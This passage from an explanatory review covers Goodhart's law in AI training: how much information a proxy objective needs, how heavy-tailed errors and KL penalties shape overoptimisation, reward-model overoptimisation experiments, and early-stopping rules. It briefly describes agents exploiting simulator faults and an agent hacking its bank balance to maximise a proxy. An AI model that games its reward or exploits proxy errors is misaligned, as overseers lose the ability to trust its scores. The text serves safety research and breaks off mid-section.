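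Average performance is catastrophic if the proxy contains less information than D ÷ a. Here D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that does so with a probability equal to the threshold's lower limit. An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over environments, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

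Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a true value of 1, or unsafe, with a true value of 0. The outcomes might be sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which one. The agent then chooses the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. To make the agent safe at least half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in about half the groups. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group does not help the designer identify the safe outcomes in the others, so the designer has to supply information for each group separately.

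In this case, the primordial value equals the fraction of outcomes that are safe, and it can serve as the second coin's probability. If one outcome in 100 is safe and the threshold is 0.5, then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

With 1,000 groups, the proxy needs at least 2,330 bits of information. The table shows how the requirement grows.

| Fraction of outcomes that are safe | Attainability | Minimum information |
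|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 2.33 million bits |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 14 million bits (1.7 megabytes) |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 14 trillion bits (1.7 terabytes) |

The requirement grows only about sixfold if safe outcomes become ten million times rarer, but a millionfold if outcomes become a million times less attainable.

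### What kind of agent, and averaged over what?

The optimiser in this theorem knows its environment exactly and always chooses a policy with the highest expected proxy score. It breaks ties by a fixed rule, so the theorem doesn't cover every possible choice among tied policies.

The theorem also concerns an average over possible true goals, environments and proxies, so it doesn't imply that a proxy with too little information fails in every world. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent whose true value is 0.9 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest counts as catastrophic, because its average is 0.45.

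A badly specified goal is dangerous only to the extent that an agent is capable of acting on it. Marklund and colleagues show, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that a suitably limited agent can beat the contemporary value even if its proxy contains very little information. The agent is a KL-penalised maximiser whose base distribution gives equal probability to each of the best policies that someone could choose without information. It knows the environment exactly, but the penalty limits how far it departs from those policies.

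The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple of true value plus random noise. As the agent begins to optimise, true value rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. Suppose there are many starting policies, half worth 1 and half worth 0. An uninformed choice is then worth 0.5, and the variance is 0.25. If the multiple is 0.1, the initial rate is 0.025. With β = 10, true value rises to about 0.5025.

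The gain can therefore be tiny. The result also requires the starting policies to differ in true value at least some of the time, since otherwise all the agent's choices are equally good. It guarantees only that some proxy and some strength of optimisation improve on the contemporary value. If the proxy were noise minus a small multiple of true value, even the weakest optimisation would do harm on average.

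### How far do the assumptions carry?

Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that current industrial AI development produces. But their main theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the value of any other. Designers rely on the opposite when they train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and expect it to generalise to similar cases.

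A second version of the theorem allows some generalisation by using the attainability of known groups of outcomes with equal true value, instead of the attainability of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not reduce the requirement much. If each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, then the group is no more attainable than any single outcome in it.

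That condition seems too strong. For example, the group of outcomes in which the electricity supply stays on all year contains an enormous number of possible records of sensor readings and messages. The chance that the agent could produce any particular record may be one in a million, but in almost every environment it could produce at least one. The group's attainability is then close to 1, and the requirement falls from 14 million bits to about 14. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a short description of the goal would be safe.

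Their estimate for the coding agent also looks too high. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But D depends on how hard it is to identify some safe outcome, not on how long it takes to describe a particular one. If one outcome in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough to identify one. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, only about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion outcomes could be safe.

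The theorem also assumes that the range of results an agent could choose from is unrelated to which outcomes are good. But for the contemporary value to exceed the primordial value, policies chosen in ignorance must tend to have good results. Both can be true if good outcomes are easy to reach by accident, perhaps because people have arranged the world that way. If ordinary life is already bad, or if an agent acting in ignorance can do great damage, the gap between the two values narrows or disappears.

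Finally, the theorem covers only fixed *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. It therefore doesn't cover an agent trained to imitate human actions. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy a system whose settings no longer change. Such a system may not be maximising anything, and they leave its safety to future work.

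### Is a return to the start catastrophic?

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa use "catastrophic" for a milder result. They studied cases where the proxy equals true value plus an independent error, and found conditions under which average true value returns to what it would be with no selection as selection on the proxy becomes increasingly strict. They called this catastrophic because all the benefit of selection disappears.

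A commenter objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it is no worse than not optimising, since that is where people started. The word might have the opposite effect to the one intended, because a company could read the theorem as proof that it would do no harm in the worst case, and proceed at full speed. The commenter wanted to keep "catastrophic" for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI system diverting the resources people depend on.

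Thomas and Kwa answered that they were thinking of the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting", where a network that learns a second task loses its ability to do the first. Its performance on the first task falls to about chance, but not much lower. They also pointed out that average true value can't fall below its level without selection when the error is independent of true value. To model anything worse, they would have needed to assume some dependence between the two, and they found no simple way to do so.

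They also questioned whether the unselected level is harmless. The commenter seemed to be thinking of an agent that acts at random and can't do much damage. But returning to the base distribution could be a disaster if it consists of random states of the world, or of the actions of a very capable system that nobody has aligned. Marklund and colleagues' baselines help clarify this disagreement. Falling to the level of an uninformed policy wastes effort, while falling to the level of an arbitrary goal may destroy most of what people value. The theorem doesn't determine which of these the base distribution resembles.

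### A ladder of outcomes

These definitions are easier to compare if we order the possible outcomes from mild to severe and illustrate each one with the example of happiness and beauty.

| Outcome | Example | Related terms |
|---|---|---|
| Short of the best | Any final value below 6.64 | Positive ideal proxy loss (Neth) |
| Past the peak but above the start | From (2, 2): 4, then 6, then 4.25 | Overoptimisation without harm |
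| Below the start | From (3, 3): 6, then 4.25 | Harm; positive actual proxy loss (Neth) |
| At the level of an unrelated goal | 0, if an optimiser spends all it can on something else | Catastrophic (Marklund and colleagues) |
| Without lower limit | Impossible while happiness and beauty have lower bounds | Catastrophic (*Take Goodhart Seriously*) |

Thomas and Kwa's outcome lies between the second and third rows, exactly at the starting level. Cross and colleagues' full catastrophe has no fixed row because it depends on the worst value in the world they consider. In the example that value is 0, the same as the level of an unrelated goal, but it can be far lower where worse outcomes are possible.

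The order of the rows also assumes that people start reasonably well off. If they started at (0, 0), where true value is 0, an optimiser with an unrelated goal would leave them no worse off.

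## How does the spread of the proxy's errors decide what hard selection does?

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still mislead an optimiser, because measurements contain errors. Suppose each option's proxy score is

M = G + X,

where G is its true value and X is the error. The optimiser selects above a threshold, m. An option can clear a high threshold because it is good, because its error happens to be large, or both. The distributions of G and X determine which explanation becomes more common as m rises.

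If G and X are independent and standard normal (with an average of 0 and a variance of 1), an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2, as before. More generally, if G and X are any independent normal variables with an average of 0, an option's expected true value is its score multiplied by G's share of the total variance.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an analyst who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a variance of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 but the chosen project is worth 0, so the average disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the projects' true values move further apart. *Correction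 to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this finding still held.

The curse does not make selection harmful. The three projects are equally good, so the analyst loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate. Likewise, the option that scores 4 disappoints anyone who expected 4, but it is still 2 points better than the average option.

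Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which discount each estimate according to its unreliability and can also change which option is chosen. Suppose true value has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An option that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 4 × 1/4 = 1. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected true value of 3 × 1/1.5 = 2, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

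### Why heavy tails change the result

How well hard selection works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed and power laws are heavy-tailed.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by comparing the ways an option can reach a high score, such as 10. If the true value G and the error X are both standard normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If both instead have a heavy-tailed distribution with density proportional to e^(−√|x|), the combination of 0 and 10 is 3.7 times as likely as that of 5 and 5.

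Under heavy tails, a very high score usually comes from a very high true value or a very large error, but not both. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, almost all the options that clear a high threshold have ordinary true values and very large errors. Their average true value is close to the average of all the options, so hard selection gains almost nothing. If true value has the sufficiently heavier tail, the options that clear the threshold have very high true values and ordinary errors, and hard selection works well.

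The technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), proves that average true value returns to its unselected level under four conditions:

- G and X are independent.
- G has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The probability that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large number must approach twice the probability that one error does.
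- G has a lighter tail than X by more than a linear factor. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(G > t) ÷ P(X > t) must approach zero as t grows.

The proof divides the possible true values into four ranges and shows that none of them shifts the average in the limit. The appendix illustrates the ranges with a threshold of 25 and cut-offs at −4, 4 and 21.

| True value | Why this range does not shift the average |
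|---|---|
| Below −4 | Such values are rare, and the error would have to exceed 29 |
| −4 to 4 | The error is almost equally likely to make up the difference anywhere in this range, so true value keeps its original distribution |
| 4 to 21 | Value and error would both have to be fairly large, but a large sum almost always comes from one large term |
| Above 21 | Such options barely need any error, but they are much rarer than errors of the same size |

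These statements are approximate at a threshold of 25. As the threshold rises, the cut-offs at −4 and 4 slowly move outwards, and the approximations become exact.

The condition about a linear factor is needed because of the last range. Options in that range have a true value of about t or more, so they can noticeably raise the average even if they make up only one in t survivors. Suppose P(X > t) falls like 1/t³. The condition holds if the tail of the true value falls like 1/t⁵. But if it falls like 1/t⁴, the rare excellent options keep the average a fixed amount above its unselected level, however high the threshold is.

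The result reverses if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential. Thomas and Kwa prove that average true value then rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit and the error's tail meets a further condition that rules out sudden drops. Normal errors meet this condition.

Exponentially distributed errors are the borderline case, where average true value levels off as selection gets harder. If true value is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average levels off at about 0.90 when the error averages 0.1, and at about 0.58 when the error averages 1.

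### Can independent error do harm?

Error that is independent of true value cannot make selection lower average true value below its unselected level, however heavy the error's tail. Among options with the same error x, the threshold keeps those with a true value of at least m − x and removes the worse ones, so the group's average true value rises or stays the same. Because G is independent of X, every such group has the same average true value before selection, so the average over all the survivors cannot be lower than that.

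The same reasoning extends to best-of-n and KL-penalised maximisation, because both multiply an option's probability by a factor that rises with its proxy score. Among options with the same error, this shifts probability towards the better ones. Independent error can therefore cause overoptimisation under these optimisers, but not harm measured from the base distribution.

These optimisers lower true value only if the proxy's error depends on true value, and they can do so even when the proxy is unbiased. Suppose 90% of options are worth 1 and have no error, while the other 10% are worth −9 and have an error of either +20 or −20, with equal probability. Errors average zero among both the good options and the bad ones. But the good options all score 1, while half of the bad ones score 11. Any threshold between 1 and 11 keeps only bad options, so average true value falls from 0 to −9.

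### How strict is too strict?

The theorem about heavy-tailed error describes the limit, so a designer cannot use it to decide when to stop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a case where true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, with density proportional to x^(−b). The table gives the average true value of the survivors when b = 3.5 and the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.99.

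| Share of options kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| 14% | 0.93 |
| 3.5% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.83 |
| 0.01% | 0.67 |
| 1 in a million | 0.53 |

The peak comes at about 3.5%. Past that point, stricter selection replaces excellent options with ordinary ones that have large errors.

The negative correlation that makes this a strong failure by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition arises because, among options that pass the threshold, better ones have lower average scores. Suppose the threshold is 10. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and errors that large average about 16.7, which is also its average score. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors that large average 15, so its average score is 16. If the error is exponential instead, errors above any level exceed it by the same amount on average,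 so the two options have equal average scores and the correlation is zero.

As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against keeping a smaller share of options than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of true value. This ratio is about 48% when the correlation between the proxy and true value is 0.9, and about 14% when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious for the case in the table, where keeping 1% is still better than keeping 14%. It also doesn't suit normal errors, because stricter selection then always helps.

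If true value also follows a power law, the problem may not appear until selection is much harder. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 that of true value. The correlation becomes negative only when the optimiser keeps about one option in 4 million, so testing the proxy on a few thousand options would probably reveal no problem.

They also tried a log-normal error, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. In their numerical calculations, average true value rose, fell and then rose again, though they doubt the calculations are reliable. Even if the second rise is real, the average must eventually return to 0.5 by Thomas and Kwa's theorem, because a log-normal error is subexponential and true value is bounded in this example.

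In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, true value is always negative, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value. But the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse options. Its exponent b is 5 for an option worth 0, 4.5 for one worth −1 and 4.1 for one worth −9. Options with heavier-tailed errors dominate at very high scores, so stricter selection favours ever-worse options and average true value falls towards minus infinity.

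A simulation of a recommendation system gives a more concrete example of dependent error. Each candidate system adjusts its recommendations in response to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. True value and the proxy both measure the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, but the proxy underestimates the drift. Their correlation was 0.8. Among 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score (61,099) had a true value of 986, while the highest true value was 56,539.

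### When the error depends on true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi do not assume independence. They define four classes by what happens to the survivors as the threshold rises.

| Class | Correlation between M and G | Average of G | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | G follows a power law and X has a lighter tail |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum | G and X are independent and normal |
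| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum | G is bounded and X is exponential |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum | G is lowest where X is largest |

Under these definitions, every strong failure is also a weak failure. None of them depends on the starting level of true value, so a weak failure can be a large gain. For instance, when the exponential error averages 0.1, hard selection raises average true value from 0.5 to 0.90, and this counts as a weak failure.

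Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true value depends on the error, and average true value falls as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. A simplified version with b = 3 behaves the same way. Suppose the error X is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x², and true value is 2/X², so options with larger errors are always worse. True value then ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1.

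An option with an error of 10 has a true value of 0.02 and a proxy score of 10.02. When the threshold m is high, the score is almost entirely error, and the options that pass are those with errors above roughly m. Their true values are spread evenly between 0 and about 2/m², so they average about 1/m². If b is 4, errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, an option with error X has a true value of 2/X³, and the average falls to about 1/m³.

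| Threshold m | Average true value, b = 3 | Average true value, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0081 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The lighter tail gives worse results at a given threshold because large errors are rarer. An error above 10 occurs in 1 in 100 options if b = 3 and 1 in 1,000 if b = 4, and in this example the worst options have the rarest errors. The difference disappears if we measure the budget by the share of options kept, because the top 1% average 0.01 in both cases.

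Strong failure can happen without a heavy tail. If the error were normal and the options with the largest errors were still the worst, average true value would also fall to its minimum. When error and true value depend on each other, the error's tail alone does not determine the outcome.

### Some policy or the optimal policy?

Selection above a threshold is a simple model of optimisation. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually maximise a learned reward, which is the proxy, with a KL penalty instead. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the penalty protects against errors in the reward. Their theorems cover different sets of policies.

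| Assumption | Conclusion | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy is heavy-tailed under the base policy | Average proxy score is as high as you like, with a divergence as small as you like | At least one |
| True value is light-tailed under the base policy | Average true value approaches its base level as the divergence approaches zero | Every policy with a small enough divergence |
| True value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit | Average true value rises without limit as the penalty β approaches zero | The optimal policy |

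The first two results don't require independence. Together, they imply that if the proxy is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies have an enormous average proxy score, a tiny divergence and almost the same true value as the base policy.

Such a policy copies the base policy nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output with an extreme score. Suppose the base policy's proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so the average score is 1.5. The new policy raises the probability of scores above t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities among outputs above t or among those below it.

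| t | Base probability of a score above t | New probability | Average proxy score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The extreme scores become rarer in proportion to their size, so the average stays at 16.5 while the divergence shrinks towards zero. With a higher probability of 1/t^0.8, the average grows without limit and the divergence still vanishes. This can't happen with a light tail. For example, if the base scores follow a standard normal distribution, a divergence of 0.151 nats can raise the average by at most 0.55, and a divergence of 0.0003 nats by at most about 0.02.

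These policies are not optimal. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), an earlier version of this work, points out that the penalised objective has no maximum when the proxy is heavy-tailed, so no policy is optimal. Some policies reach ever-higher scores by moving far from the base policy, and true value may rise under them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce this result, though that depends on how the training proceeds.

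Their theorem about the optimal policy also needs a slightly stronger assumption than light tails. An optimum exists for every β only if the proxy's tail falls faster than every exponential. If it falls like e^(−x), for example, the objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less.

The difference between "some policy" and "the optimal policy" matters because training may never find the policies that the first theorem describes. Reinforcement learning usually makes an output more likely after sampling and scoring it. In the last row of the table, a training run that sampled a billion outputs from the base policy would have about a one in a billion chance of drawing even one that scores above a million. The theorem shows that this failure is possible despite the penalty, but not that training will produce it.

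A commenter argued that if training does sample such outputs, people should be able to spot their scores as outliers. The reply conceded this, and the post now describes the failure as "difficult" to notice instead of impossible. The remaining worry was about future systems that could work out which actions would score highly without trying them first.

In one variant of the objective, every near-optimal policy fails this way. The developer passes the average proxy score through an S-shaped function with an upper limit, then subtracts the divergence. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so a policy can come close to the limit only by making its divergence tiny. If the proxy is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, all near-optimal policies therefore have a true value close to the base level.

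Kwa and colleagues suspect that a fixed cap on the divergence would have a similar result, though they offer a toy argument for this rather than a theorem. A policy could raise its average proxy score by making its rare extreme outputs even more extreme, and stay within the cap by using less of its divergence to improve its ordinary outputs.

### How heavy are the tails of reward models?

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (based on Pythia) and one with 7 billion (Starling). They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and another 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with Starling alone. A reward model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, what matters is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores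 well over the range that an optimiser can reach.

The Pythia model's scores on random text were roughly normal, and so were Starling's on the text from Llama. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret because one outlier may have indicated a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the text from Llama because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

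Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the base policy. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the base policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.019 (calculated from the paper's inputs, though the paper gives 0.026). Selecting high-scoring outputs from the base policy would raise the average score far more for the same divergence.

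This is fairly good evidence that these two models do not allow the easy exploit in the first theorem. It is weaker evidence about the models' errors, because Kwa and colleagues measured total scores and inferred that the errors were probably light-tailed too. They also searched only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Other sources of reward may have heavier tails. An agent that exploits a fault in a physics simulator can sometimes score thousands of times more than usual. Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, so an agent that maximises its expected wealth might try to hack its bank account to show an enormous balance, even if the chance of success is tiny.

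A designer can sometimes make the tail lighter. Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents extreme values, but an agent that trades shares would then have no reason to avoid losses beyond the limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging several evaluators gives a score with as heavy a tail as the worst evaluator's. If one evaluator in ten overrates an option by a million points, the average rises by 100,000, while the median hardly changes.

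### Are real errors independent?

The most common objection to Thomas and Kwa's model is that real errors depend on true value. One commenter used smiles as an example of a proxy for happiness. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of inanimate copies of smiling faces. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal may be a good guide to its quality until a proposal contains extremely skilful manipulation. The commenter didn't expect such failures to look anything like independent noise.

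Thomas and Kwa agree that it is unrealistic to assume error is independent of value, because they expect ambitious plans to vary more in true value and also to be harder to evaluate. They defend independence as a starting point because some features of a plan, such as impressive vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise its rating without affecting its value much. They also wanted to show that a proxy can fail even without any harmful link between error and value.

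They hoped to prove similar results under weaker assumptions, but the obvious ways fail. Suppose true value is standard normal, and options with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. All other options have no error. The proxy is unbiased and the errors are light-tailed. If every option had this error, an option that scored 10 would have an expected true value of 2, and stricter selection would raise the average true value of the selected options without limit. With errors only in the middle range, the expected true value at a score of 10 is about 0.56, because an option with that score is almost always an ordinary one with a large error.

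Kwa and colleagues report that average true value in this example returns to 0 under hard selection, but it approaches 1. An option worth 1 needs a smaller error than an option worth 0 to reach the same threshold, and for normal errors this advantage grows as the threshold rises. The correction doesn't affect their main point, which is that measuring the best options more accurately, while leaving the errors on ordinary ones unchanged, limits a gain that would otherwise be unlimited.

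*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a stronger conclusion from this literature, arguing that general-purpose AI systems are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome and that strong failure is therefore the plausible default under heavy optimisation. Ignorance about the errors is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make strong failure the most likely outcome. Strong failure also requires particular conditions, such as errors that are largest for the worst options.

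The best reason to expect the errors to depend on true value may be experimental. Gao and colleagues found that true value fell when they optimised small reward models hard. Independent, light-tailed errors should not cause such a fall, yet the tails that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true value, because outputs that exploit an error may also have features that people dislike. They do not rule out heavy tails in the models that Gao and colleagues used, or in parts of the open models that their search missed.

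## What happens when different optimisers are run on the same proxy?

Gao and colleagues optimised the same proxy reward models with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true value. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained the proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements. They set the starting language model's average score to zero, so a negative average means harm.

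Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the rise and fall of true value under each optimiser, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the optimiser:

- best-of-n: true value = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true value = d(α − β ln d)

They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

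The paper focuses on the fall in true value from its peak, but its curves also imply a point where true value returns to zero and harm begins.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α ÷ 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where true value returns to zero | α ÷ β | e^(α/β) |
| KL divergence at the return, as a multiple of that at the peak | 4 | about 7.4 |

If true value under best-of-n peaks at 2.25 nats, which takes about 25 draws, it returns to its starting level at 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 draws. If it peaks at 16 nats under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 118 nats. A developer who goes somewhat past the peak therefore loses part of the gain but still ends up above the starting level. These figures assume that the curves hold far beyond the peak. The reinforcement learning curve is already wrong very close to the start, where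 it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and later. Under best-of-n, halving β doubles the peak's height and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look very different at equal KL divergence but more alike at equal proxy scores. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning has the lower true value at first but reaches a higher peak. Which optimiser seems better depends on how far someone optimises and on whether they measure that by KL divergence or by proxy score.

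Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to some of their reinforcement learning runs. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise true value. Its effect on true value was like that of stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

A larger starting model did not overoptimise more. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started from a higher true value. But true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true value was nearly the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

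### One riddle

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also show the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Draws | Answer chosen | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
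| 30 | Something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

True value rises, falls and rises again, but never drops below its level for the first answer. On this riddle, someone who stopped at 100 draws would have overoptimised without doing harm.

The last row shows a problem with the stand-in for true value. The riddle's answer is a sponge, yet the 6-billion-parameter model scores the pothole higher. By the experiment's measure, the search ended with its best answer, but most people would say that it found the right one at 10 draws and then replaced it with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the stand-in and what people want.

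### How often does true value fall in random environments?

Small artificial environments avoid this problem because the experimenter can write down the true reward exactly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated many of them, including grids, cliffs that an agent can fall off, branching trees and environments with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made proxies by mixing the two in varying proportions.

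They optimised each proxy with two methods. Both start from a policy that picks actions at random and become greedier as optimisation pressure increases. One adds a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually reduces that bonus. The other chooses each action with a probability that depends on how much proxy reward can follow it. True value fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

The 19.3% figure counts declines from the peak. Some of these cases may have ended below the random policy and others well above it, so the figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs. It also depends on the mixtures chosen, since optimising a proxy that consists mostly of the true reward rarely produces a decline. The figure is good evidence that such declines are easy to produce without deliberately designing a bad proxy, but it is a poor estimate of how often they happen in practice.

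Karwowski and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who wrote proxies by hand for several environments and found that most of them led to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues add that the same work found phase transitions, or abrupt changes, in some settings. A smooth curve fitted to weaker optimisation would be of little use for predicting such changes.

The choice between the two methods made little difference to how often true value fell. Myopic agents, which give little weight to later rewards, tended to lose slightly less true value from its peak. According to the fitted line, raising the discount factor (the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before) from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the average drop from about 0.4% to about 1% of the possible range of true reward. The discount factor explains less than 1% of the variation between environments,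 so myopia offered little protection here. The number of states had no significant effect.

### Why the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric explanation. A policy's visit counts place it at a point in a region with flat sides, and each reward function rises fastest in one direction. An optimiser that climbs the proxy by the steepest route moves in a straight line until it meets a side of the region. It then has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower true value even though the old one raised it.

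Suppose a robot has up to 10 hours a day for cleaning and cooking. The true value of an hour is 2 for cleaning and 1 for cooking, but the proxy swaps these values. The robot starts with 4 hours of cleaning and 3 of cooking.

| | Cleaning | Cooking | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| No spare time left | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Full maximisation | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

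While there is spare time, the steepest route adds two hours of cooking for every hour of cleaning, and both the proxy and true value rise. Once the day is full, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing cleaning with cooking. Each hour it replaces adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from true value, and true value ends below its starting level. If the robot had started with 2 hours of each, true value would have risen from 6 to 14 and then fallen to 10. That fall would not count as harm, because true value would still have ended above its starting level.

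A turn doesn't always lower true value. If the proxy gave cleaning a weight of 3 and cooking a weight of 1, the robot would replace cooking with cleaning after the turn, and true value would rise to 20. The weights would still be wrong, but the error would not matter at this edge. A turn is generally less likely to lower true value when the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is smaller. In their experiments, Karwowski and colleagues found larger drops in true value at larger angles.

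After each turn, the proxy also rises more slowly per unit of distance travelled. This is a warning sign, because where the proxy barely rises, a slightly different true reward could be falling.

### Early stopping and its cost

Karwowski and colleagues turn this warning sign into a stopping rule. The designer supplies an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser stops as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times its steepest possible rate. They prove that no true reward within an angle θ of the proxy can have fallen before that point.

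For the robot, the angle between the two sets of weights is about 37 degrees, and its sine is 0.6. The proxy's steepest rate is the square root of 5, or about 2.24, so the threshold is about 1.34. After the turn, the rate is 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the robot at 5 hours of each task, where true value peaks at 15.

The rule also stops the robot there if the proxy is exactly right, because the designer allowed for an error of up to 37 degrees. True value would then be 15 instead of a possible 20. If the designer had wrongly assumed the error was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be about 0.58, and the robot would carry on to the end and cause the same harm as it would without the rule.

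With a correct limit, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of true reward on average, depending on the environment. The median loss was often much lower than the mean. In the random environments, the median was about 0.1% and the mean about 10%, but in the cliff environments the median was above 40%. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. Applying it also requires estimates of the visit counts, which can be noisy and resource-intensive to obtain in large environments.

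### Four shapes under selection

A turn in the path can explain why true value rises and then falls, but selection among a model's outputs can produce that shape and the other three that Khalaf and colleagues describe. All four are easiest to see if we rank outputs by proxy score and let u be an output's position, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The table uses invented true values and shows their average under best-of-n.

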